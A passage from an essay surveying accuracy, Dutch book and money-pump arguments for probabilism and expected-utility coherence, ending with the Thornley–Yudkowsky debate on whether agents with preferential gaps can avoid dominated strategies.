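Pettigrew wrongly assumed that the gap is a strictly convex function (roughly, one whose graph curves upward like a bowl) and that a smallest gap must therefore exist. Nielsen showed that the gap needn't be strictly convex, and that strict convexity wouldn't guarantee a minimum anyway. For example, the function that equals (x − 1)² for x from 0 up to but not including 1, and equals 1 at x = 1, is strictly convex, but it gets as close to zero as we like without reaching it. Some scoring rules also give infinite penalties, which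 Pettigrew's last step doesn't handle. Nielsen repaired the argument by proving that the gap can't jump upward at a limit as this function does, which is enough for a minimum to exist.

Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, reached the same theorem independently with a geometric proof. Probabilism therefore doesn't depend on additive scores.

The accuracy argument no longer needs separability across propositions, but it still uses a form of separability across states. Strict propriety compares expected scores, and an expected score is the sum of the scores in each state, weighted by that state's probability. An agent who rejects expected utility because she cares about how outcomes are spread across states could reject strict propriety for the same reason.

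### When scores jump

Pruss suggests some exceptions to score continuity, which seems plausible because a tiny change in credence shouldn't make a large difference to accuracy. If knowledge has special value and requires a credence above some threshold, crossing that threshold might bring a sudden gain. On a question as central as whether life has meaning, it might matter a great deal whether a person's credence is above or below one half. And being certain of a falsehood might be much worse than being nearly certain of it.

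Pruss's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows which jumps cause problems. It measures accuracy instead of inaccuracy, so higher scores are better. With two possible states, we can plot each coherent set of credences as a point whose coordinates are its scores in the two states. If we stretched an elastic band around all these points, part of the band would face up and to the right, toward higher scores in both states.

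If all the scores are finite, the exact condition is that plotted points lie arbitrarily close to every point on that part of the band. When it holds, every incoherent set has a coherent rival that scores better in both states, provided that the scoring rule leads everyone with coherent credences to expect her own to score better than any incoherent ones. When it fails, at least one rule that meets this proviso leaves some incoherent set without such a rival. The same condition works with more than two states if the band is replaced by its higher-dimensional equivalent. Rules with infinite scores need an additional condition on the limits of expected scores.

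Continuous rules always meet the condition, but Pruss constructs a strictly proper rule that doesn't. The rule uses two circles of radius 1, the first centered at (1, 0) and the second at (0, 1). The probabilities of states 1 and 2 are the coordinates of the tip of an arrow from the origin, and θ is the arrow's angle above the horizontal axis. If state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, the scores in the two states are the coordinates of the point at angle θ on the first circle, (1 + cos θ, sin θ). Otherwise they are the coordinates of the corresponding point on the second circle, (cos θ, 1 + sin θ). Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score about 1.71 in state 1 and 0.71 in state 2. If the credence in state 2 is even slightly higher, those scores are nearly reversed. The elastic band runs straight across the gap between these two points, and no coherent credences have scores in that gap.

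Suppose the rule gives credences of 0.6 and 0.6 a score of 1.2 in both states, and every other incoherent pair a score of zero. Someone with coherent credences always expects her own credences to score at least 1.207, so the rule is still strictly proper. But no coherent pair is sure to score higher than 0.6 and 0.6, because every coherent pair scores less than 1.2 in at least one state. Those on the first circle score at most 0.71 in state 2, and those on the second score less than 0.71 in state 1.

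The theorem still holds for some other discontinuous rules. Pruss constructs one by taking a continuous rule and lowering the score of anyone who gave zero probability to the state that turns out to be actual, by any amount, finite or infinite. There is some reason to want such a penalty, because if someone gives a state zero probability, ordinary Bayesian updating on evidence she thought possible will never raise that probability above zero.

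The theorem can therefore still hold when a scoring rule treats certainty specially, but it can fail when the score jumps in the middle of the scale. Restoring additivity doesn't prevent this failure, since Pruss cites a result by Schervish and colleagues that strict propriety and additivity are not enough without continuity. Pruss also observes that the only philosophical reason anyone has given for the geometric condition is that it follows from the stronger assumptions people already made.

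### How much depends on propriety?

The simplest measure of inaccuracy may be the absolute difference between a credence and the truth, which gives a credence of x a penalty of 1 − x if the proposition is true and x if it is false. This measure is additive and continuous, but it is not proper, because a person with credence 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 if she reports 0.6 and 0.47 if she reports 0.65.

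*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) shows how the accuracy argument can fail when inaccuracy is measured by adding up the distance between each credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). An urn contains a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone will draw one at random. Whichever ball is drawn, credences of 1/3 in each color have a total inaccuracy of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while credences of zero in each color have a total inaccuracy of 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. The incoherent credences therefore dominate the coherent ones, even though anyone who holds them has no confidence in any of the three colors while knowing that one of them will be drawn.

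Norton generalizes the example by changing the exponent in the Brier score. The table gives the total penalty in the urn case for someone with the same credence in all three colors. This penalty is the same whichever ball comes out.

| Exponent | Credence 0 | Credence 0.2 | Credence 1/3 | Credence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 1.333 | 1.400 |
| 1.5 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.971 |
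| 2 | 1.000 | 0.720 | 0.667 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.528 | 0.370 | 0.344 |

The coherent credences of 1/3 have the lowest penalty only when the exponent is 2. Lower exponents favor credences that add up to less than 1, and higher exponents favor credences that add up to more. Norton shows that with three or more outcomes, even an exponent of 1.99 or 2.01 would undo the result, although the favored credences would be very close to coherent. Under all these rules, the penalty is lower for more confidence in truths and less in falsehoods. Norton concludes that accuracy by itself determines very little.

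However, strict propriety is sufficient but not necessary for the accuracy argument. For example, the square root of the Brier score is the straight-line distance from the truth. Levinstein points out that this measure is improper, since someone with credences of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.1 in its negation expects 1 and 0 to be more accurate. But taking a square root doesn't change which of two scores is lower, so the same credences dominate each other as under the Brier score. An accuracy theorist could in principle defend this distance directly, but she would still need a reason to exclude rules such as the absolute difference, and strict propriety is the most general reason available.

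### Can strict propriety be defended without assuming probabilism?

Joyce's later defense starts from the idea that a good measure of accuracy should never lead people with reasonable, coherent credences to expect other credences to be more accurate. If a woman did expect this, then on grounds of accuracy she should adopt the other credences, although she had learned nothing new. That would be strange if her original credences were reasonable, as coherent credences often are. Someone who knows that a die is fair, for example, should have credence 1/6 in each face. A good measure of accuracy shouldn't rule out such credences in advance.

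Norton objects that the argument guarantees a place only for coherent credences, by assuming that they are always best by their own standard. Given that assumption, the theorem ensures that no incoherent credences can be best by theirs. Leitgeb and Pettigrew made a similar complaint in 2010 about one of Joyce's conditions, asking why only probability functions should have a guaranteed place. Norton regards the whole project as circular, because any premises strong enough to prove probabilism must already contain it.

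That last claim would make every valid argument circular, including proofs in geometry, since the premises of a valid argument are together at least as strong as its conclusion. A better version of the charge is that nobody would have a reason to accept strict propriety without already accepting probabilism. Norton offers some evidence for this. If someone with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A uses those numbers as weights to calculate her expected Brier score, she does best by reporting 0.5 and 0.5, so the rule gives her an incentive to misreport her beliefs as coherent. But as Norton also says, it is unclear what an expectation calculated from incoherent credences means.

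Pruss strengthens the objection by answering that question with a method called the level set integral. The value of a gamble is its lowest payoff plus, for each step up to the next payoff, the size of the step multiplied by the credence that the gamble pays more than the lower amount. If a ticket pays 10 when A is true and nothing otherwise, someone with credence 0.6 in A values it at 0 + 10 × 0.6 = 6, whatever her credence in not-A. For coherent credences, the method agrees with ordinary expected value. It also works for incoherent credences that give 0 to the impossible, 1 to the certain, and at least as much to a proposition as to any other that implies it. People who use the method always prefer an option that is better in every state, and they can avoid many of the betting arguments against incoherence.

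Such a person might have credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. Her Brier score is 0.52 whether or not A is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50, and lower scores are better, so she expects those credences to be more accurate. An accuracy theorist concludes that there is something wrong with her credences. She can reply that her credences are reasonable and that a person with reasonable credences shouldn't expect others to be more accurate, so there must be something wrong with the Brier score. She is using the same principle that Joyce used to defend propriety.

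Pruss turns this into a general proof that four claims can't all be true:

- Her preferences always favor an option that is better in every state.
- Some incoherent credences are rational.
- Nobody with rational credences expects other credences to be more accurate.
- Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every state.

If some incoherent credences are rational, the fourth claim implies that they have a rival, and the first implies that their holder prefers it. This contradicts the third claim. The accuracy theorist resolves the contradiction by rejecting the second claim, but an opponent can reject the fourth instead.

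The opponent's position has drawbacks. Pruss proves that if a rule treats all the credences she considers rational in this even-handed way, it can't be strictly proper. Under a mild further condition, some coherent credences will also have the same score as some incoherent ones in every state, so accuracy gives no reason to choose between them. She might accept that, or decide that scoring rules are the wrong tool for the subject.

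The accuracy theorist can also reply that propriety for coherent credences is common ground, because almost everyone agrees that coherent credences can be rational, whereas the rationality of incoherent ones is disputed. This is a fair answer to Norton but a weaker one to Pruss's opponent, who accepts propriety and thinks the reason for it applies more widely. Pruss concludes that the accuracy arguments provide some evidence for probabilism, though not much. That seems right for someone who already has a workable way to act on incoherent credences, but someone with no such method and no prior view about probabilism has more reason to be persuaded.

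Philosophers may also agree on less than it seems. Some hold that rational credences must give every possibility a positive probability, or must allow learning from experience, which excludes some coherent credences. If even one coherent set q is irrational, we have no reason to require that q have a better expected score, calculated with q itself, than every alternative. Pruss defines a rule that gives every incoherent set the same scores as q and leaves the scores of coherent sets unchanged. The rule is continuous and strictly proper everywhere except at q. Since no coherent set does better than q in every state, none does better than an incoherent set in every state either.

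### From weak to strict

Joyce's argument about switching without evidence has another gap, because it shows at most that people with coherent credences shouldn't expect other credences to be more accurate. This condition, called weak propriety, allows ties in expected accuracy, so even a rule that gives everyone the same score satisfies it. The theorem needs strict propriety, which requires people with coherent credences to expect all other credences to be less accurate.

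Campbell-Moore and Levinstein, in *Strict Propriety is Weak* (2021), derive strict propriety from weak propriety and two other assumptions. These are additivity and strict truth-directedness, which requires the score to improve whenever some credences move closer to the truth and none move away. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein consider truth-directedness non-negotiable and additivity plausible.

Pruss (2022), in *Truth-directedness and propriety of scoring rules does not imply strict propriety*, shows that the proof needs additivity. The counterexample is a rule that replaces a person's credences in A and not-A with the nearest coherent pair and gives her the Brier score of that pair. The rule is continuous, weakly proper and strictly truth-directed. If A is true and she raises her credence in it, for example, the nearest coherent pair also moves toward the truth. But credences of 0.6 and 0.6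 get the same score as 0.5 and 0.5, so the rule doesn't penalize the incoherent pair. An accuracy theorist can therefore either assume strict propriety directly, without additivity, or derive it from additivity and face the objections about errors of different sizes and Bob's age.

Pruss also questions truth-directedness. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in both heads and tails, and then a head injury lowers her credence in tails to 0.49. If the coin lands heads, her credences are closer to the truth than before, but it isn't obvious that she is better off, since they no longer add up to 1. A probabilist who thinks coherence matters for accuracy has reason to hesitate before saying that she is.

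### A practical defense

Levinstein's *Pragmatist's Guide* considers what a credence is worth to someone who will have to act on it, rather than trying to justify propriety from accuracy alone. A person with credence 0.3 in rain may later have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive or accept a bet, and she doesn't yet know which decision she will face. The less accurate her credence, the more likely she is to make a choice that turns out badly. Levinstein uses a 1989 theorem by Schervish to show that averaging over the possible decisions produces a proper scoring rule.

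Suppose, for example, that each decision has a threshold t between 0 and 1, and the person takes a precaution only if her credence in rain is above t. If it rains and she took no precaution, she loses 1 − t. If it stays dry and she took one, she loses t. With these losses, she should be indifferent when her credence equals t. Suppose also that all thresholds are equally likely. With credence x, her average loss if it rains is the integral of 1 − t from x to 1, which is (1 − x)²/2. If it stays dry, her average loss is the integral of t from 0 to x, which is x²/2. These are half the Brier penalties.

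If she expects some thresholds more often than others, the same calculation gives a different proper rule. The calculation never gives the absolute difference, because that rule would sometimes give a worse score to the credence that leads to better decisions.

This explains well why a person who acts on probabilities should care about proper scores, but it doesn't independently support probabilism. Levinstein assumes that the agent is coherent and maximizes expected utility, on the grounds that she would otherwise be open to Dutch books. The practical defense therefore relies on the betting argument that Joyce wanted to do without.

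### Which score, and how many propositions?

Levinstein's approach implies that different people should use different scoring rules, depending on the decisions they expect to face. The philosopher Aaron Bronfman raised a problem that this variety creates for someone who wants to measure accuracy for its own sake. The theorem shows that under each acceptable rule, incoherent credences have a coherent rival that is certain to score better, but it doesn't show that the same rival does so under every rule.

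In Pettigrew's example, Phil has credence 0.9 in X and 0.2 in its negation. The logarithmic score, a strictly proper rule, penalizes a credence x by −ln x if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. Under this rule, the coherent credences certain to improve on Phil's are those that give X between about 0.849 and 0.859. The spherical score, also strictly proper, uses penalties of 1 − x/√(x² + (1 − x)²) and 1 − (1 − x)/√(x² + (1 − x)²), respectively. Its range is about 0.839 to 0.848. The ranges don't overlap, so no coherent alternative is certain to be better under both rules.

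Whether this matters depends on what makes a rule acceptable. If one rule is correct but Phil doesn't know which, the situations he considers possible differ in which rule is correct, and no alternative is better in all of them. If accuracy is too vague to single out one rule, an alternative should presumably count as an improvement only if it is better under every acceptable rule, and here none is. The argument succeeds if each person must choose a rule and stick to it, but Pettigrew thinks that is too much to demand.

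Joyce replies that the argument only has to show that Phil's credences are flawed, not how to fix them. Levinstein also doubts that Bronfman's objection works. Pettigrew takes the objection seriously enough to add a condition, that the distance from one set of credences to another must be the same in both directions, which leaves only the Brier score. The economist Reinhard Selten had used a similar condition in 1998. Norton objects that the truth and a guess about it have different roles, so a measure of the distance between them needn't be the same in both directions.

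All of these results also assume a finite number of propositions. With infinitely many possibilities, scoring rules of the required kind may not exist. Pruss reports that no scoring rule is strictly proper for probabilities defined on every subset of an infinite set if those probabilities only have to add up for finitely many alternatives at a time. Requiring them to add up for infinite sequences of alternatives makes such a rule possible in some cases, but not for as many coin tosses as there are real numbers. Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, calls the restriction to finitely many propositions a significant limitation that Dutch book arguments don't share.

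## What does the Dutch book argument have to assume?

The betting argument for probabilism is older than the accuracy argument. Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. Suppose someone has credence 0.60 in both A and not-A. She will pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if A is true, and another 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if A is false. If a bookmaker sells her both, she spends 1.20 and exactly one bet pays out, so she loses 0.20 whether or not A is true. If both credences were 0.40, the bookmaker would buy the two bets from her for 0.80, and she would have to pay out 1.

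### The theorem and its converse

De Finetti's theorem generalizes the example. If someone's betting prices break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices will lose her money in every case.

The proof takes the axioms one at a time. If an agent prices a bet at −0.10, she will pay someone 0.10 to accept a bet that can only benefit them. If she prices a bet on a tautology at 0.90, she will accept 0.90 for a bet that is certain to cost her 1. She would violate additivity if she priced a bet on one horse at 0.20, a bet on another horse in the same race at 0.30, and a bet that pays if either wins at 0.60. She would then sell the two separate bets for a total of 0.50 and buy the combined one for 0.60. Whichever horse wins, the combined bet pays her exactly what she owes on the other two, so she never recovers the 0.10 difference.

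In 1955 the mathematicians Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets at prices obeying the axioms guarantees a loss. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that this is easy to show using expected values. If prices are probabilities, every bet at its price has an expected value of zero, and so does any finite collection of bets. A collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value.

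The argument needs both the Dutch book theorem and its converse. Hájek remarks in *Dutch Book Arguments* that everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, but that this is no reason to follow the rule if those who follow it die too.

Both results are about prices, while probabilism is about credences.

### From credence to price

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states the usual link between credences and betting prices: someone with credence p in a proposition ought to pay p × S for a bet that pays S if it is true. De Finetti identified credences with betting prices, but the two can differ. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* gives the example of the proposition that the agent won't buy any bets today. She may be 90% sure of it and still refuse to pay anything for a bet on it, because buying the bet would make the proposition false.

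The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a less contrived case. Someone has to post a price for a bet on a statement that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable. But if she posts a price of 0.5, an opponent who takes the right side of the bet is guaranteed to win money from her, whereas a price of 0 or 1 might be correct. So she has a reason to post a price that differs from her credence.

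Brian Hedden objected in 2013 that the link conflicts with expected utility itself. Take the agent with credences of 0.60 and 0.60 again, and let her use both numbers to calculate the expected utility of paying x for the bet on A:

0.6 × (1 − x) + 0.6 × (−x) = 0.6 − 1.2x

This is positive only if x is below 0.50. By the same calculation, she will pay at most 0.50 for the bet on not-A, so she spends no more than 1 on the pair and loses nothing, even though her credences are incoherent. We get a price of 0.60 only if we weight the second term by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 instead of by her actual credence in not-A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the link between credence and price presupposes a significant part of probabilism, namely that credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1.

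Hedden's way of calculating prices doesn't protect every incoherent agent from a sure loss. Suppose an urn contains a red, a green and a blue ball, and an agent has credence 0.5 that the next ball drawn will be red and 0.5 that it won't, and likewise for green and blue. The calculation gives a price of 0.50 for a bet on each color, so she pays 1.50 for three bets that together return 1. Wroński and Godziszewski, in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, specify which incoherent agents they think are immune.

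Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, suggests a permissive reply, on which an agent may pay any price that either rule allows. The first agent may then pay 0.60 for each bet, but she doesn't have to. This is enough for a revised argument against credences that permit a sure loss, but not enough to predict that she will suffer one.

### Pricing several bets together

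Even if an agent's credences fix the price of each bet, the bookmaker's profit depends on the total. The Dutch book argument therefore assumes the package principle, which says that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values. Frederic Schick attacked this principle in 1986, arguing that an agent can value each of two bets at 0.60 and still refuse to pay 1.20 for the pair when she can see that it will return 1.

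Whether this protects her depends on what she does when the bets arrive one at a time. If she judges each bet in isolation and objects only to the bundle, the bookmaker can offer the bets separately, and she still loses 0.20. Ramsey thought it absurd for a choice to depend on the form in which the options are offered.

But she can also value each new bet by what it adds to the ones she already holds. She can do this with the level set integral, which Pruss uses to value gambles when credences are incoherent. It values either bet alone at 0.60 and the pair at 1, because the pair pays 1 for certain. After paying 0.60 for the bet on A, she will therefore pay at most 0.40 for the other, so she at worst breaks even. She avoids the loss just as the pizza customer did, by considering her choices together. Someone who asked for the price of each bet separately would wrongly predict that she would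 pay 1.20 for both.

Brad Armendt, who defends the Dutch book argument, describes the flaw it exposes as giving two different evaluations to the same thing. That description fits the agent who takes the bets separately and refuses the bundle, but not the agent who keeps track of her holdings, since she values the pair at 1 however she gets it. Armendt replies that the values of bets generally add up, and that the assumption suits the argument's purpose. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* nonetheless aims only to set out what the argument presupposes, and doesn't claim that everyone must accept its conclusion.

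Placing one bet can also interfere with another by changing how likely it is to pay off. In Hájek's example, he is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics. Once he has bet on Labour, the bet on her mood is worth less. If the argument were restricted to bets that don't interfere, the theorem would no longer cover everyone, because a person's only incoherent credences might concern propositions whose bets do interfere.

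The package principle is hardest to defend when there are infinitely many bets. Dutch book arguments can handle infinitely many propositions only by adding up infinitely many values. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne describe an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. If Eve eats infinitely many of them, God will expel her from the Garden, and she wants above all to stay. For each piece, she is better off eating it, whatever she decides about the rest. But if she eats every piece, she is expelled. They conclude that someone can be perfectly rational and still be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book.

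### Stakes and the value of money

The bets so far have paid out in units that are always worth the same to the agent, but the value of a dollar can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus. He might risk two dollars on either of two wagers for the chance of winning enough to buy a newspaper, but he won't take both and risk having to walk home. He breaks the package principle for the ordinary reason that he needs his bus fare.

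De Finetti's solution was to keep the stakes small. Suppose a woman has $100, her utility for money is the square root of the amount she has, and her credence that a coin will land heads is 0.5. The most she will pay for a bet that returns $100 on heads is $43.75. After buying it she would have either $156.25 or $56.25, whose square roots, 12.5 and 7.5, average 10, the utility of her current $100. Her price would therefore suggest a credence of 0.4375 instead of 0.5. For a bet that returns $1, she will pay up to about 49.94 cents, which suggests a credence of about 0.4994.

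Small stakes create a different problem because, as Ramsey had already noticed, people may not bother with trifles. There may be only a narrow range of stakes that are large enough to care about and small enough not to distort the price.

Ramsey measured stakes in ultimate values instead of money, and a modern defender could likewise measure them in utility. But utilities, like the losses in the complete class theorem, usually come from a representation theorem, and Ramsey's own theorem yields coherent credences along with the utilities. Hájek observes that the Dutch book argument may then be superfluous, because the representation theorem already provides an argument for probabilism.

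### Taking either side of a bet

The agent with credences of 0.60 and 0.60 loses by buying bets. To exploit an agent with credences of 0.40 and 0.40, the bookmaker has to persuade her to sell bets, and the standard argument assumes that she will buy or sell at the same price.

The woman with $100 pays at most $43.75 for the $100 bet on heads but won't sell it for less than $56.25, and her prices for tails are the same. If the bookmaker sells her both bets at her buying prices, she spends $87.50 and gets back $100. If he tries to buy both from her, he can't get them for less than $100 in total. Her buying prices add up to less than the payout, as if her credences were incoherent, but no bookmaker can use them to guarantee her a loss.

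Pruss's rule produces a similar gap even when utility is linear in money. Someone who follows it with a credence of 0.40 in A and 0.40 in not-A will pay up to 0.40 for a bet on A but demand at least 0.60 to sell one. Darrell Rowbottom pointed out a more mundane reason for a gap. A seller collects money at once and pays out later, if at all, while a buyer has to wait for any winnings.

An agent can also avoid losses by refusing to bet, whatever her credences. Some defenders of the argument have therefore imagined forced betting, in which she must post prices and an opponent chooses the stakes and the side. If the opponent is competent and wants her money, this gives her a reason to post coherent prices, but she can do so without changing her credences.

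### Sure gains

Another objection, from Hájek, grants all four assumptions. If the agent with credences of 0.60 and 0.60 will take either side of each bet, she will also sell both. She then collects 1.20 and pays out 1, for a certain profit of 0.20. Reversing every bet in a Dutch book always turns the sure loss into a sure gain, and Hájek calls the reversed set of bets a "Czech book". If openness to sure losses were a reason to obey the probability axioms, openness to sure gains would seem an equally good reason to break them.

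The objection works because the argument usually assumes that agents accept bets that are exactly fair by their own credences. On that assumption, only incoherent agents can be certain of a profit. Hájek repairs the argument by replacing "fair" with "fair or favorable". Someone with credences of 0.50 and 0.50 will then sell each bet for 0.60, which is more than she thinks it is worth, and she too will make a certain profit of 0.20. Everyone can now make a sure gain, but only incoherent agents can face a sure loss, because a finite collection of bets that are each fair or favorable by coherent credences can't have a negative expected value.

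The repair restores the difference between what coherent and incoherent agents will accept, but it doesn't guarantee that incoherent agents end up poorer, since one surrounded by generous bookmakers could still do very well. A sure loss also isn't always the worst option. As Hájek notes, losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

### What the bets reveal

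David Christensen thinks the losing bets reveal a defect that incoherent credences already have, even if no one ever offers the bets. He argues that the losses themselves don't make the credences defective. If thought police tortured everyone with incoherent credences, incoherence would be unwise, but that wouldn't make it a fault in anyone's beliefs.

Christensen replaces the claim that agents will accept certain bets with the claim that their credences "sanction" those bets as fair. He then considers a simple agent, who values only money and values every dollar equally. If the agent's credences are 0.60 and 0.60, they sanction paying 1.20 for a return of 1, which is bound to leave the agent worse off by the only standard it has. Christensen concludes that these credences are defective, and that they must also be defective in people with more complicated values.

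This deals with the bus fare and the missing bookmaker, but the package principle is harder to remove. Even if an agent who follows Pruss's rule cares only about money, and values every dollar equally, his credences will sanction each purchase at 0.60 but not the pair at 1.20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related objection, that a simple agent's beliefs sanction bets only in combination with his preferences, so the fault may lie in the combination.

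Christensen's reading is most persuasive for mistakes such as being more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow. That looks like an error about the weather, regardless of the person's preferences. But Pruss's rule already forbids it, since it requires at least as much credence in a proposition as in anything that implies it. The dispute is over cases like 0.60 and 0.60, where the only objection is that the credences sum to more than 1.

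### The version for updating beliefs

In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani defends the betting arguments for the probability axioms but leaves open whether one works for conditionalization, the rule that on learning E a person's new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given E. David Lewis devised the standard argument, in which the bookmaker trades at two different times. Suppose a woman has credence 0.5 that the barometer will fall tonight and credence 0.8 in rain tomorrow given that it falls, but plans to move to only 0.6 if it does. The bookmaker sells her a bet that pays 1 if the barometer falls and it rains (for 0.40), one that pays 0.80 if the barometer doesn't fall (for 0.40), and one that pays 0.20 if it does (for 0.10). If it doesn't fall, she has spent 0.90 and receives 0.80. If it falls, she receives 0.20 and sells the first bet back for 0.60,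 her new price, so she again loses 0.10. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit only if she has settled on this plan beforehand. She must also know in advance what she might learn, and the possibilities must not overlap. Dmitri Gallow showed that if they do, people who conditionalize can lose too. Suppose one of three numbered cards lies face down, and a woman knows she will learn either that it isn't card 3 or that it isn't card 1. If she conditionalizes on whichever she learns, her credence in card 2 is certain to rise from 1/3 to 1/2, so she will sell a bet on card 2 for 1/3 today and buy it back for 1/2 tomorrow.

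## Must an agent that avoids sure loss rank every pair of options?

Someone with coherent credences may still be unable to rank two outcomes. Completeness, the first of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, rules this out, and an agent that violates it has no utility function to maximize. Thornley's case against coherence arguments rests mainly on this axiom.

### Gaps and ties

Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose a woman prefers neither. If she is indifferent, the two are exactly tied, and adding a dollar to the egg will make her prefer it to the album. If she has a preferential gap, she will still have no preference between the egg with the dollar and the album, even though she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

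No assignment of utilities can represent a gap, though equal utilities can represent a tie. If the egg with a dollar and the egg alone each had the same utility as the album, they would have the same utility as each other, but she prefers the egg with the dollar.

Even if she has to take one of the two, her choice doesn't show that she prefers it, because she may pick arbitrarily. A gap in her preferences shows up only over many choices. She sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album, she still does both when the egg comes with a dollar, and she never takes the egg alone when she could have the egg with a dollar.

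### The money pump

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A is the egg with a dollar, A− is the egg alone, and B is the album. The woman prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of them. She can take A now or move on to a choice between B and A−. She knows all this from the start.

Moving on is consistent with her preferences, because it can get her B and she doesn't prefer A to B. Taking A− at the second step is also consistent with them, because she doesn't prefer B to A−. But if she does both, she ends up with the egg alone when she could have had the egg and the dollar. If she tosses a fair coin at each step, this happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so over a hundred such problems she can expect to forgo $25.

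Unlike the pizza customer, whose preferences drove her into each trade, the woman here could have chosen otherwise at both steps without going against anything she wants. Decision theorists call this kind of pump non-forcing. A defender of the coherence argument can still say that a competent agent wouldn't run a one-in-four risk of a pointless loss.

### Thornley's policy

Thornley's answer is a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. If the woman passes up A, the policy rules out A−, so she takes B. She now gets A half the time and B half the time, and she never gets A−.

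The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes made her act against her preferences. Thornley proves that it never does, on three assumptions. Her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades she will face, and she can use backward induction, which means predicting her later choices and taking them into account in earlier ones. Suppose she first chooses between X and moving on, and then between Y and Z:

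1. She moves on only if at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. If both were worse, she would foresee this and take X.
2. Suppose that the policy then makes her act against a preference. It must forbid one option, say Y, and leave only Z, although she prefers Y to Z.
3. The policy forbids Y only if she prefers X to Y. By transitivity, she also prefers X to Z.
4. Both Y and Z are then worse than X, which contradicts the first step.

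The argument also holds for longer menus. Suppose the agent chooses a permitted option and prefers no other permitted option to it. Then she doesn't prefer any forbidden option to it either. The policy forbids an option only when she has already turned down something she prefers to it. If she preferred a forbidden option to her choice, she would also prefer the option she had turned down, and the policy would have forbidden her choice too.

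Foresight matters less when the agent can refuse every swap she is offered. The policy always lets her keep what she holds, because that is no worse than anything she has turned down. If she prefers what she is offered, transitivity ensures that the policy also allows the swap. She needs foresight when moving on could leave her with only bad options. Thornley thinks that if she fails to foresee this, the fault is in her information rather than her preferences.

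### What the pump assumed

With no earlier offers, the woman might choose either the album or the egg alone, but she chooses the album if she has just turned down the egg with a dollar. The pump works only if her choices ignore what she turned down earlier.

This is separability applied to time, since it requires her to assess each choice by looking only at what lies ahead. The package principle imposed a similar requirement on bets, and there too an agent could avoid the loss by keeping track of what she had already done. Hammond's theorems use a closely related premise from the general theory of choice over time.

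The advice to ignore sunk costs is meant for people who let the past override something they now want. It seems to support the premise, because it suggests that A shouldn't affect a choice between B and A− once A is out of reach. But the woman has no preference between B and A−, so she can choose based on her history without overriding anything she now wants.

Much depends on this pump because Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness. Thornley pointed out, about transitivity, that adding a small bonus to one of two tied options makes the agent prefer it, but if there is a gap between the options, she may still have no preference. The same problem arises for any pump that starts from an agent who lacks some required preference, because without completeness she may have a gap instead of a tie or the opposite preference.

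### Can a trader push an agent across the gap?

Yudkowsky's plan of swapping unranked goods fails against an agent that follows Thornley's policy, because the agent refuses the swap that would complete the money pump.

Yudkowsky then asked for an example of a powerful system that is neither a maximizer nor open to dominated strategies. He compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock, to which the complete class theorem doesn't apply because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock can be described as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. An agent can have a gap in its preferences only if it prefers some options to others. A commenter added that an agent with such gaps can still accept obvious bargains. For example, someone who can't rank an apple and a banana can still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000.

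Another commenter objected that Thornley had replaced one assumption about preferences with several others, about known trades, backward induction and a special policy. The commenter added that the resulting agent was barely distinguishable from a maximizer. Thornley accepted the first point, and the second for an agent with a single gap, but noted that an agent can have any number of gaps. Thornley also granted that people who build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, may get something very close to an expected-utility maximizer. But Thornley rejects the claim that a powerful agent with gaps would later turn into a maximizer in order to avoid money pumps. The coherence argument's conclusion could therefore still be true of many systems for other reasons.

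### Gains from filling the gap

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* objects that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by filling them. It models the agent as a committee in which each member has a utility function and a veto, so the committee prefers one option to another only if every member does. In its example, John and David share a pizza. John's utilities are 2 for mushroom, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy, while David's are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

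Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. Someone then offers them anchovy if they started with mushroom, or pepperoni if they started with anchovy. With both vetoes in force, they keep what they have, which is worth 1.5 on average to John and 2 to David. If they agree beforehand to give up these vetoes, they get anchovy half the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half, which is worth 2 on average to John and 2.5 to David.

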